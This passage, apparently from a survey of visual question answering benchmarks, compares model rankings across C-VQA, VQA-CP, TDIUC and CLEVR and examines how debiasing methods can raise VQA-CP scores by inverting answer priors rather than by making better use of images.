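C-VQA and VQA-CP v1 split the same pool of questions differently, and Agrawal and colleagues trained four of the same model designs on both. The table combines results from their two papers, which give slightly different VQA v1 scores for the simple network, so each loss in accuracy is calculated from the VQA v1 score in the same paper.

| Model | VQA v1 | C-VQA | VQA-CP v1 | Loss on C-VQA | Loss on VQA-CP v1 |
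|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with the image | 54.23 or 54.40 | 46.69 | 23.51 | 7.54 | 30.89 |
| NMN | 54.83 | 49.05 | 29.64 | 5.78 | 25.19 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 45.25 | 26.88 | 10.61 | 28.98 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 54.15 | 34.39 | 6.82 | 26.58 |

If new pairs lowered a model's accuracy as much on VQA-CP as on C-VQA, they would explain 6 to 11 points of its loss on VQA-CP, and changed priors would explain the other 18 to 23. This estimate is rough because C-VQA also changes the priors for some prefixes and its pairs are new in a stricter sense, so its losses may be larger than those new pairs cause on VQA-CP. They may also be smaller, because a new pair could be harder when its answer has never followed that prefix, which happens throughout VQA-CP but only sometimes in C-VQA.

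The mix of question types does not explain the difference. Yes/no questions make up about 37% of the VQA v1 validation set, 39% of the C-VQA test set and 41% of the VQA-CP v1 test set, as calculated from the published scores. With VQA-CP's mix, MCB would have scored 61.4% on VQA v1 instead of 61.0%.

Yes/no questions give the clearest evidence that priors matter more than new pairs. In both re-splits, a yes/no question that occurs in both training and test must have opposite answers. Only VQA-CP also reverses the answer for every other question with the same prefix. The four models lost 7 to 12 points on yes/no questions in C-VQA and 42 to 45 in VQA-CP v1. Reversing the answers to individual questions therefore seems to lower scores much less than reversing them for whole prefixes. However, only about 38% of C-VQA's test questions occur in its training set, so most had no answer to reverse.

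These results are much less informative about individual models. On VQA-CP v1's number questions, Agrawal and colleagues report scores between 11.2% and 11.8% for all four models, and 11.1% for the blind network. The yes/no scores also differ by less than five points. The ranking on VQA-CP therefore depends mainly on the remaining questions, about colours, objects and places, where scores range from 17.4% to 39.9%.

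On those questions, C-VQA and VQA-CP v1 rank the four models in the same order: MCB, NMN, SAN, then the simple network. On the ordinary split, SAN scores higher than NMN. Two explanations fit these scores. SAN may have memorised more question-answer pairs, which would hurt it on both re-splits, or it may depend more on priors, some of which change in both.

Researchers could separate the two causes by keeping the test questions fixed and changing only the training data. One training set would omit red plates but add other red things to keep "red" common. Another would keep the red plates but remove most other red things. A model that fails after training on the first set either has trouble with the new combination of "red" and "plate" or follows a narrow prior about plates. If it fails after training on the second, it is following the broader prior about colours.

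In all the comparisons in this section, each design is trained separately on each benchmark. MCB trained on C-VQA and MCB trained on VQA-CP are therefore different networks that learned from different questions. Passing one test and failing the other shows how a design responds to two training sets, but no single trained network necessarily does both.

### Six models on all three benchmarks

Shrestha and colleagues tested six models on all three benchmarks and on CLEVR, the dataset of rendered shapes, and gave every model the same kind of image features. The models were UpDn, BAN, MAC, RN, their own RAMEN, and the Question-Conditioned Graph (QCG), which links image regions into a network whose connections depend on the question. The columns are ordered from highest to lowest VQA v1 score.

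| Benchmark | BAN | RAMEN | UpDn | QCG | MAC | RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | 62.98 | 61.98 | 60.62 | 59.90 | 54.08 | 51.84 |
| VQA v2 | 67.39 | 65.96 | 64.55 | 57.08 | 54.35 | 60.96 |
| TDIUC (arithmetic MPT) | 71.10 | 72.52 | 68.82 | 65.57 | 66.43 | 65.06 |
| C-VQA | 57.36 | 58.92 | 57.01 | 56.45 | 50.99 | 48.11 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.31 | 39.21 | 38.01 | 38.32 | 31.96 | 26.70 |
| CLEVR | 90.79 | 96.92 | 80.04 | 46.73 | 98.00 | 95.97 |
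| CLEVR-CoGenT, condition A | 92.50 | 96.74 | 82.47 | 59.63 | 98.04 | 96.45 |
| CLEVR-CoGenT, condition B | 79.48 | 89.07 | 72.22 | 53.45 | 90.41 | 84.68 |

RAMEN came first on TDIUC and C-VQA, and BAN came first on VQA-CP v2, just ahead of RAMEN. RN came last on all three.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

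ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, TDIUC and C-VQA disagree only about MAC and QCG, which swap fourth and fifth place. Each has *d*² = 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The correlations for these six models are:

| | C-VQA | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v1 | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDIUC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
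| C-VQA | | 0.89 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| VQA-CP v2 | | | 0.94 | −0.26 |

### Whether the benchmarks measure separate abilities

Such close agreement would be surprising if the three benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and only 37 of these, about 5%, have a rank correlation of 0.77 or higher with a given ranking. Only 12 reach 0.89.

The order of models on VQA v1 matches their order on each of the three benchmarks about as closely as those three orders match one another. A researcher could have predicted most of the order on C-VQA and VQA-CP from ordinary VQA v1 scores alone. The simplest explanation is that some models are generally better at answering questions about photographs, so they score higher on every test that uses photographs. The low correlations with CLEVR fit this explanation, since they show that the order does not hold for every kind of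 image.

VQA v1 and VQA-CP could still measure different abilities even if models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, since some models may simply be stronger overall. Testing whether VQA-CP measures something that VQA v1 does not would require comparing many models with similar VQA v1 scores to see whether their VQA-CP scores differ consistently.

Six models are too few for that, and some of the correlations depend on very small gaps between scores. On VQA-CP v2, BAN is 0.10 points ahead of RAMEN, and QCG is 0.31 ahead of UpDn. If both gaps had gone the other way, the models would rank in the same order on VQA-CP as on C-VQA, and VQA-CP's correlation with TDIUC would be 0.94 instead of 0.77. The lower correlation is therefore no evidence that VQA-CP and TDIUC agree less than the other pairs of tests.

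Much of the agreement also comes from MAC and RN, which rank in the bottom two on VQA v1, C-VQA and VQA-CP. The correlation between C-VQA and VQA-CP is 0.89 across all six models, but 0.60 without these two.

*Improved RAMEN* (Gamage and Lim, 2021) reports a second set of results on all three benchmarks, from eight variants of RAMEN that combine the image and the question in different ways. Four of the variants use a transformer, a kind of network that processes all the regions at once. Three of these four did badly almost everywhere, which Gamage and Lim attribute to slow training that they didn't have time to finish. The rank correlation between VQA v1 and VQA-CP v2 is 0.66 across all eight variants but −0.40 without those three, so a few weak models can create most of a positive correlation.

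The negative figure is not reliable either, since the five better variants differ by at most 1.3 points on VQA-CP and 2.3 on VQA v1. Retraining alone can change scores by about as much. One of the eight variants is the original RAMEN, and its scores differ from those that Shrestha and colleagues reported:

| | VQA v1 | TDIUC | C-VQA | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEN, Shrestha and colleagues | 61.98 | 72.52 | 58.92 | 39.21 |
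| RAMEN, Gamage and Lim | 63.30 | 66.48 | 56.98 | 37.61 |

Gamage and Lim call the differences minor and say that they kept the original settings. But they used batches of 256 examples, while Shrestha and colleagues used batches of 64, which may explain part of the gap. The gap on TDIUC is six points, enough to move RAMEN from first to third in the six-model comparison.

In Shrestha and colleagues' data, TDIUC's normalised score has a rank correlation of 0.71 with VQA-CP v2 results, slightly lower than the 0.77 for ordinary MPT, even though normalisation reduces the reward for guessing common answers. They treat a large fall in score after normalisation as a sign of weaker resistance to answer biases. Yet BAN, whose score falls the most, by 30.5 points, came first on VQA-CP, while MAC, whose score falls less than any except RAMEN's, came fifth. The two benchmarks may not detect the same kind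 of dependence on priors, although six models are too few to be sure.

### What MAC lost on new combinations

Shrestha and colleagues write that MAC had the largest drop from VQA v1 to C-VQA, and suggest that its reasoning steps could not combine concepts from real photographs effectively. Their own scores contradict this:

| | BAN | RAMEN | UpDn | QCG | MAC | RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from VQA v1 to C-VQA | 5.62 | 3.06 | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.09 | 3.73 |
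| Loss from CLEVR-CoGenT A to B | 13.02 | 7.67 | 10.25 | 6.18 | 7.63 | 11.77 |

BAN lost the most on C-VQA and RAMEN lost the least. MAC's loss was the second smallest, both in absolute terms and as a proportion of its VQA v1 score.

MAC had the second-smallest loss on both C-VQA and CLEVR-CoGenT, so the paper is wrong to contrast a large loss on the first with a small one on the second, where the new combinations are of shapes and colours. MAC's C-VQA score is low because it started from only 54.08% on VQA v1, nine points below BAN. MAC seems to do poorly on photographs in general, and these scores give no reason to think that new combinations hurt its performance more than they hurt other models'.

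BAN's large losses on both tests look like better evidence of a problem with new combinations. However, BAN started with the highest VQA v1 score, so its score had further to fall. QCG had the smallest loss on CLEVR-CoGenT, but this is unimpressive because it also had the lowest score in both conditions.

The comparison with VQA v1 is also flawed because the models could choose from 2,185 answers on that dataset, but only from the 1,000 most frequent training answers on C-VQA and VQA-CP v2. The shorter list excludes some correct answers, so part of the three to six points lost on C-VQA may be unrelated to new combinations. But a shorter list may also make guessing easier, and the net effect is unknown without a run that uses the same list for VQA v1 and C-VQA.

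The natural comparison for VQA-CP v2 is VQA v2, but on VQA v2 the models had 3,129 possible answers and trained on both the training and validation data. Differences between the questions alone can't easily explain why RN scored 9.1 points higher on VQA v2 than on VQA v1 while QCG scored 2.8 points lower. Drops in score calculated from those VQA v2 results would be even less reliable than the drops on C-VQA.

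### Changing one part of a model

Whole models differ in many ways at once. *MUREL* (Cadene, Ben-younes and colleagues, 2019) makes a narrower comparison between MuRel, which relates every pair of image regions and refines the result over several steps, and an attention model. The two models have about the same number of parameters, and they use the same image features and training procedure.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | TDIUC (simple accuracy) |
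|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 63.44 | 38.04 | 86.96 |
| MuRel | 65.14 | 39.54 | 88.20 |

MuRel gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points on each dataset. The full model and three reduced versions, which lacked the pairwise comparisons, the repeated steps or both, ranked in the same order on all three datasets.

MuRel does better than the ordinary attention model on all three datasets, but that doesn't show it is more resistant to changed priors. Its gain on VQA-CP is slightly smaller than its gain on VQA v2, and both models lost about two-fifths of their accuracy when the priors changed. These numbers hardly support Cadene and colleagues' conclusion from the VQA-CP result that MuRel is less prone than ordinary attention models to overfitting to questions.

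MuRel is also an extreme case of passing one test and failing another. It scored 95.75% on TDIUC's object presence questions and 61.78% on its counting questions, but only 42.85% on VQA-CP v2's yes/no questions and 13.17% on its number questions. A design that can learn to detect and count objects from one dataset can therefore fail at similar questions after training on another. The two datasets' questions differ in more than their priors, since most of TDIUC's come from templates. But random guessing would score about 60% on VQA-CP v2's yes/no questions, and MuRel's much lower score suggests that the reversed answers caused the failure.

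Even a single benchmark's overall score can combine a pass and a failure. MuRel beat GVQA by 8.2 points on VQA-CP v2, although GVQA was 15 points better on yes/no questions. MuRel's advantage came from questions about colours, objects and places, where it scored 45.04% and GVQA 22.14%. The attention model also beat GVQA, by 6.7 points, so most of MuRel's lead probably comes from newer image features and other improvements that it shares with the attention model. Cadene and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the comparison with GVQA unfair.

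Farazi, Khan and Barnes (*Accuracy vs. Complexity*, 2020) varied only the stage that combines the image with the question. The table leaves out the weakest of their eight methods, which added the image and question features together and came last on all three datasets. C-MLP concatenates the features and passes them through a small network. The other six approximate the products of image and question features in different ways.

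| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | TDIUC, simple accuracy | TDIUC, arithmetic MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MLP | 58.50 | 31.38 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| MCB | 58.15 | 30.87 | 81.9 | 67.9 |
| MLB | 57.16 | 31.52 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Mutan | 58.94 | 31.32 | 82.7 | 66.2 |
| MFB | 58.31 | 33.05 | 83.6 | 68.1 |
| Block | 60.49 | 34.45 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| MFH | 60.53 | 34.60 | 84.3 | 68.3 |

C-MLP has the second-highest simple accuracy on TDIUC, only 0.3 points behind MFH, but it is 3.2 points behind MFH on VQA-CP. Farazi and colleagues take this as a sign that C-MLP generalises less well and does best where it can use cues in the wording. But C-MLP is also 2.0 points behind MFH on VQA v2, where the priors do not change, so only about 1.2 points of its VQA-CP deficit are specific to that test. It still beats MCB on VQA-CP.

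Across these seven methods, the rank correlation between TDIUC's MPT and VQA-CP v2 is 0.76. VQA v2's correlations are lower, at 0.54 with TDIUC and 0.57 with VQA-CP. TDIUC and VQA-CP might therefore both measure something that VQA v2 does not. But five of the seven MPT scores lie within 0.8 points of one another, so retraining could easily change their order.

Image features can also reverse a ranking. On VQA v2, MFH scored higher with features from the image network ResNet-152 (60.5%) than with those from SENet-154 (59.6%), but on VQA-CP v2 it scored higher with SENet-154 (35.9% against 34.6%). Comparing two models that use different features therefore cannot show which one reasons better.

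Farazi and colleagues also claim state-of-the-art results on all three datasets, but each result comes from a different system. On TDIUC they used MFH in their own model, on VQA v2 they built it into another group's attention network, and on VQA-CP they built it into RUBi, a debiasing method. The claim does not hold for simple accuracy on TDIUC, where their model scored 86.33% and MuRel had scored 88.20% a year earlier. Their arithmetic MPT of 81.54% on TDIUC may be a misprint. It is 9.7 points above the figure they list for Block, the next best model in their comparison, while their simple accuracy and harmonic MPT are each less than half a point above Block's.

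### Debiasing methods on the other two benchmarks

Very few published results show whether a debiasing method that raises a model's VQA-CP score also helps with C-VQA's new pairs or lowers accuracy on some of TDIUC's tasks. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias and lists eight debiasing methods that use them. It tests its own method only on these and on VQA v1 and v2. Farazi and colleagues worked with both RUBi and TDIUC but report RUBi's results only on VQA-CP.

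Even the usual pair of scores, on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2, comes from two separately trained networks. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) points out that researchers have to retrain their models for VQA v2 because the two datasets split the questions differently between training and test.

A debiasing method would probably lower a model's MPT on TDIUC even if it worked as intended. TDIUC's training and test data have the same priors, so a model that stops using them guesses fewer answers correctly. GVQA lost points on the ordinary VQA splits for a similar reason. The normalised score would be a fairer test, because it gives common answers less weight.

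Some methods do the opposite and give the model more information about likely answers. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple interaction learning with question-type prior knowledge for constraining answer search space*, report strong results on VQA v2 and TDIUC with one such method. For each answer, they calculate the proportion of its training examples that belongs to each question type ("two" belongs almost entirely to counting), then use these proportions to weight the answers during training. On VQA v2, this raised accuracy from 65.80% to 66.13%.

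Do and colleagues calculate the proportions separately for each answer, so "two" gets no advantage over "seven" for being more frequent. The gain therefore does not mean that the model guesses common answers more often. With this method, the model mainly learns that a counting question needs a number, which also helps on VQA-CP. A model can thus benefit from one kind of prior and still resist another.

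Training a model with labels for the task types can raise its TDIUC score more directly. The model in *Question Type Guided Attention in Visual Question Answering* scored 100% on absurd questions, which Cadene and colleagues attribute to its training with those labels. For an absurd question, the label determines the answer. Absurd questions account for all of the model's 1.21-point lead over MCB on arithmetic MPT, contributing 1.27 points.

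Mahendru and colleagues ran the closest thing to a debiasing experiment on C-VQA, adding simple questions about facts assumed in the training questions. Adding all of them raised the simple network's C-VQA score by 0.94 points but lowered its score on the ordinary split by 0.49, so a gain on new pairs can come with a loss elsewhere. Without the added yes/no questions, the C-VQA gain was only 0.07 points, which supports the suspicion that the extra questions helped mainly by making "yes" more common.

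### Reading a mixed result

Before interpreting a mixed result, it helps to check how the same design does on the ordinary split, since stronger models score higher on most tests. The gap should also be larger than the variation from retraining, which was as much as six points for RAMEN. In the table, "good" and "poor" are relative to other models with similar accuracy on the ordinary split.

| Result | Tempting reading | Other explanations | Test that would help decide |
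|---|---|---|---|
| Good on TDIUC, poor on VQA-CP | It has the visual skills but prefers priors | It learned TDIUC's templates and common answers, or it has trouble with new pairs | Re-split TDIUC by prefix and answer, and include a blind model |
| Good on VQA-CP, poor on TDIUC | It uses the image but has a narrow range of skills | Its training method suits VQA-CP's reversed priors, or a few utility questions lower its MPT | Measure accuracy on a held-out set from VQA-CP's training data, and report normalised TDIUC scores for each task |
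| Good on C-VQA, poor on VQA-CP | It can combine concepts but relies on priors | C-VQA left most yes/no and number priors in place, so guessing still worked | Run a blind model and a most-common-answer baseline on C-VQA |
| Good on VQA-CP, poor on C-VQA | It resists priors but cannot combine concepts | It follows narrower priors, such as plates being white, or never learned the rare concepts | Check whether its wrong answers are ones the object had in training, then retrain with the missing pairs restored |
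| Good on CLEVR-CoGenT, poor on C-VQA | It can combine concepts only in simple scenes | It has trouble recognising things in photographs, even in familiar pairs | Compare new and familiar pairs in the same photographs |
| Good on all three | It reasons robustly about images | Strong image features raised every score, or it uses shortcuts that still work on all three | Test one trained network on new data with a different kind of shift |
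| Poor on all three | It makes little use of the image | Training stopped too early, or its answer list lacks many correct answers | Check its accuracy on its own training data, and how many correct answers its list contains |

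## High VQA-CP scores without better use of the image

Researchers have raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 from about 40% to 62%, mainly by changing how they train it. Two papers from 2020 give strong evidence that such a gain is possible without better use of the image, although Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, for example, describe VQA-CP as a test of visual grounding as opposed to reasoning from text alone. In one of the two papers, random guesses beat nine published methods on yes/no and number questions. In the other, a training method meant to show models where to look worked equally well when it pointed them to the wrong parts of the image.

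### How debiasing methods work

Debiasing methods are training methods meant to stop a model from relying on answer priors or other shortcuts. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes their aim as good accuracy both in and out of distribution. Many train a blind model alongside the main one to find out which answers are likely given the question alone.

In adversarial regularisation, the blind model receives the main model's encoding of the question and tries to predict the answer from it. The part of the network that produces this encoding learns to minimise

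L_main − λ · L_blind,

where each L is a model's error on the training answers and λ sets the strength of the second term. The encoding should then help the main model and leave the blind one guessing. The risk is that it also loses useful information, such as that "what color" calls for a colour.

RUBi multiplies the main model's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1 from the blind model before computing the error. If the blind model favours the right answer, the error is small and the main model learns little from that example. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes this as giving less weight to examples that a model can solve without the image. In *LPF*, Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021) use a blind model to set each example's weight directly.

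Learned-Mixin combines the two models' probabilities during training. If *p*(*a*) is the main model's probability for answer *a* and *b*(*a*) is the blind model's, the combined prediction is proportional to

*p*(*a*) · *b*(*a*)ᵍ,

where *g* ≥ 0 is a strength that the network sets for each example. At test time only *p* remains. Suppose the image is no help and 90% of the training answers are "no". The combined prediction fits the training data if it equals *b*, which requires *p* to be proportional to *b*¹⁻ᵍ. With *g* = 0 the main model learns the prior, and with *g* = 1 it learns to give "yes" and "no" equal probability. With *g* = 2 it learns the prior in reverse, 90% "yes". All three fit the training data equally well.

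The LMH version adds a penalty that stops the network from setting *g* to zero. The penalty favours a larger *g*, so it can also push the model towards reversed priors.

Counterfactual methods create new training examples. CSS masks objects in the image or keywords in the question, as Si, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Check It Again*. The model can then learn that the original answer no longer follows. In MUTANT, Gokhale and colleagues removed objects from photographs, inverted colours, and negated or altered questions to make about 680,000 examples, most of them with new answers.

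They point out that this process uses no knowledge of the test answers but may still move the training priors towards the test priors. In *Enhanced Reasoning via Multimodal LLMs and Collaborative Inference*, Wen, Tan and colleagues (2025) show that the most common answer to "How many" questions in VQA-CP v2 is "2" in training and "1" in the test set. Removing one of two objects changes the answer from "2" to "1". Negating a yes/no question likewise changes the common training answer to the rare one.

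HINT and SCR use human judgements of which parts of an image matter for a question. Both measure how much an answer's probability changes when a region's features change slightly. HINT penalises a model if it ranks regions differently from people. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most supports the right answer supports a wrong one even more.

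Gokhale and colleagues list these scores on VQA-CP v2:

| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn without debiasing | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| Adversarial regularisation | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| SCR | 48.47 | 70.41 | 10.42 | 47.29 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 |
| CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |
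| MUTANT with UpDn | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 |

The large gains are on yes/no and number questions. On "other" questions (about colours, objects and places), three of the six methods score below plain UpDn, and the best improves on it by 4.7 points.

### Random guesses from inverted priors

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues explain why yes/no and number questions are so easy to improve on. For a given prefix *t*, the training and test priors are roughly inverse:

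P(*a* | *t*, train) ∝ 1 / P(*a* | *t*, test).

For a given question prefix, an answer can be the official one in the training set or the test set, but not both. If it also appears in the other set, it presumably comes from annotators who disagreed with the official answer there.

For example, suppose the training answers for one prefix are 90% "no" and 10% "yes". The reciprocals are 1/0.9 = 1.11 and 1/0.1 = 10. Dividing each by their sum gives 10% "no" and 90% "yes". If the test answers have these proportions, four blind rules have the following expected accuracies:

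| Rule | New questions with the training priors | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Draw an answer from the training priors | 82% | 18% |
| Draw an answer from the inverted priors | 18% | 82% |
| Always give the common training answer | 90% | 10% |
| Always give the rare training answer | 10% | 90% |

Teney and colleagues applied the second rule to VQA-CP v2. Their program matches a question to one of the 65 prefixes and draws an answer with probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. They excluded the rarest answers because the reciprocals of their frequencies would be very large. This left "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 other answers.

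These guesses scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, 49.30% on number questions and 0.02% on other questions, which have so many possible answers that a random draw is almost never right. The best scores among the nine published methods used for comparison were 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. The comparison did not include CSS, which scores very slightly higher than the guesses on both.

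A model can therefore reach 83% on yes/no questions using only the question's prefix, without the image or the rest of the question. Teney and colleagues argue that most methods designed for VQA-CP use the same knowledge of how the split works, deliberately or by accident. One of these methods uses the prefix labels from which Agrawal and colleagues built the split.

Teney and colleagues trained UpDn, an ordinary model, as usual and then made it always give its second-ranked answer. Its yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, although it had learned nothing new about images.

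### Test-set tuning and the missing in-distribution check

A method can come to invert priors during tuning, even though few researchers intend this. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that many papers use the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If a stronger penalty makes a model favour rare training answers, its test score rises and the researchers keep that setting. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers working on debiasing still typically use the out-of-distribution test set to choose the best model.

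Testing the same trained model on in-distribution data would reveal the inversion, because guesses that suit the test set do badly on questions with the training priors. But most papers instead retrain the model on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that inverts priors has little to invert.

To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues designed the random-image regulariser, a simple relative of adversarial regularisation. It pairs each training question *q* with its own image *v* and also with a random image *ṽ* from the same batch. If *f* gives the model's scores and *k* is the correct answer, the loss for one question is

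L(*f*(*q*, *v*), *k*) + λ · softmax(*f*(*q*, *ṽ*))ₖ.

The first term is the usual error. The second is the probability of the correct answer when the model sees the wrong image, so minimising it discourages answers that the image does not support, which could promote visual grounding. When a question has only two plausible answers, however, making "no" less likely makes "yes" more likely. Since "no" is the more common training answer, the model can learn to say "yes" whenever it gets little information from the image.

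Teney and colleagues also set aside 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions as a held-out set, so that they could test the same trained network in distribution. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Held-out set | VQA-CP v2 test | Test yes/no | Test number | Test other | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, second choice | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
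| Random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |
| Guesses from training priors | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Guesses from inverted priors | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |

With λ = 12, the setting with the best overall test score, test accuracy rises from 38.82% to 55.37% while held-out accuracy falls from 64.73% to 54.24%. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop is only 2.7 points instead of 10.5, which a reader could easily accept in exchange for a much better test score.

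Judging from the scores, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number and 56% are "other". Yes/no questions therefore contribute 11.9 points of the 16.6-point gain and number questions 4.5. The "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess, contribute only 0.1.

A gain on the test set that exceeds the loss on the held-out set is not evidence that a model uses the image. On yes/no questions, the regulariser gains 40.9 points on the test set and loses 15.2 on the held-out set. For the same type of question, random guessing, which ignores the image, gains 57.4 points on the test set and loses 14.7 on the held-out set when it switches from the training priors to the inverted ones.

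### Pointing models at the wrong regions

HINT and SCR seem less open to this objection, since they train the model directly on where to look. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether this training was why the two methods worked. All three researchers also co-wrote the paper on out-of-distribution testing, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

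They took a trained UpDn and continued training it with HINT or SCR on questions for which human cues exist. For HINT, that is about 9% of the data. They then repeated the training with irrelevant cues, made by subtracting each human importance score from 1, and with random cues. In one version of the random condition, the cues changed on every pass through the data, so the model could not even learn to look consistently at the same wrong region. The figures are averages over five runs:

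| Training | VQA-CP v2 training set | VQA-CP v2 test | Test yes/no | Test other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
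| SCR, changing random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Zeroed answers, 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

The choice of cues changed the overall test score by at most 0.2 points. The versions of either method did not differ significantly in statistical tests, and on about 90% of questions, versions with different cues were either both right or both wrong. Every version fitted the training set worse than UpDn did. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model forget its training priors.

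To test this explanation, they designed a method with no visual cues at all. It adds a second error term that treats every answer as wrong, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0),

where P is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual error for this kind of output. The second term grows steeply as a score approaches 1, so it mainly weakens confident answers. Applied to only 1% of the training data, it raised UpDn's test score to 48.9%, about as much as SCR did.

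Even with human cues, the models often relied most on less relevant image regions. For each correct answer, Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant ones. It was for only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random cues, so the human cues did improve grounding a little.

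The scores by answer type also complicate the conclusion slightly. With SCR, changing random cues beat human cues by 4.4 points on yes/no questions, but human cues were 2.9 points better on other questions. These differences cancel out in the overall scores, which the significance tests compared. Human cues may therefore have helped SCR on questions whose answers are hard to guess. But the method without cues scored 47.8% on the same questions, against SCR's 48.0%, so it is doubtful that the help came from knowing where to look.

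Random cues may also work for another reason. Teney and colleagues noticed that the answers to questions with human attention annotations are distributed more like those in the test set, so continued training on these questions could improve the test score whatever the cues were. Nobody had measured this effect, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because zeroing the answers of a random 1% of the data worked about as well.

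Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach. They point out that a model receives a list of detected image features, and if the object it is supposed to use is missing from that list, even a perfect cue points to the wrong information. They found that grounding methods can be much more effective when the features do contain the relevant content. So although HINT and SCR did not raise VQA-CP scores through better grounding, such methods might work as intended with better inputs.

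### A fairer protocol

The reviewers of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* accepted its criticism of VQA-CP. One called it a reality check and joked that it had come a couple of years late. The same reviewer asked for measures of statistical significance, and two others asked whether other datasets have the same problems. One reviewer also listed the rise from 38.82% to 55.37% as a strength, calling it a new state of the art, although Teney and colleagues had built the method to show how little such a rise can mean.

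They still consider VQA-CP useful if researchers follow certain rules:

- Test one trained model, with the same settings, on both the VQA-CP test set and 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's own training data.
- Judge methods mainly on "other" questions. Training on these alone is acceptable.
- Tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and check that the effect grows with the strength of the regulariser.
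- Average small improvements over several random seeds.

A held-out set of 8,000 questions measures overall accuracy with a standard error of about half a point, so it can easily detect a loss like the regulariser's 10.5 points. It cannot replace an out-of-distribution validation set, because the setting that works best under the training priors may not work best under new ones. Still, Teney and colleagues report that earlier work found a held-out set like this one adequate for tuning and for deciding when to stop training.

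A method that works can still lower held-out accuracy, because a model that stops using priors loses some correct guesses. This seems to have happened to GVQA on the ordinary splits. The clearest evidence of progress is a gain on both sets.

### Gains that may be real

Teney and colleagues trained and tested several methods on "other" questions alone. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with the method:

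| Method | Held-out set | VQA-CP v2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking | 45.46 → 46.79 | 31.09 → 34.25 |
| Gradient supervision | 54.74 → 56.10 | 43.33 → 44.70 |
| Unshuffling | 54.74 → 53.98 | 43.33 → 48.06 |
| Random images, λ = 4 | 59.14 → 56.89 | 45.96 → 47.95 |

Actively Seeking and gradient supervision improved both scores, which is hard to do by trading one prior for another. But the gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how results vary across seeds. Actively Seeking also started from a much weaker baseline.

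Unshuffling has the largest test gain and loses only 0.76 points on the held-out set. But it works best when it divides the training data by question prefix, the property Agrawal and colleagues used to build the split. It might help less when researchers don't know the source of a bias. Teney co-wrote the papers on all three methods, so independent replications would strengthen the evidence.

The random-image regulariser also has a reasonable setting, λ = 4, which raises the test score by 2.0 points and lowers the held-out score by a similar amount. Larger values of λ reduce both scores. Someone who tuned λ on overall accuracy would miss this setting, because yes/no and number questions keep improving as λ grows.

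### The best results of 2025 and 2026

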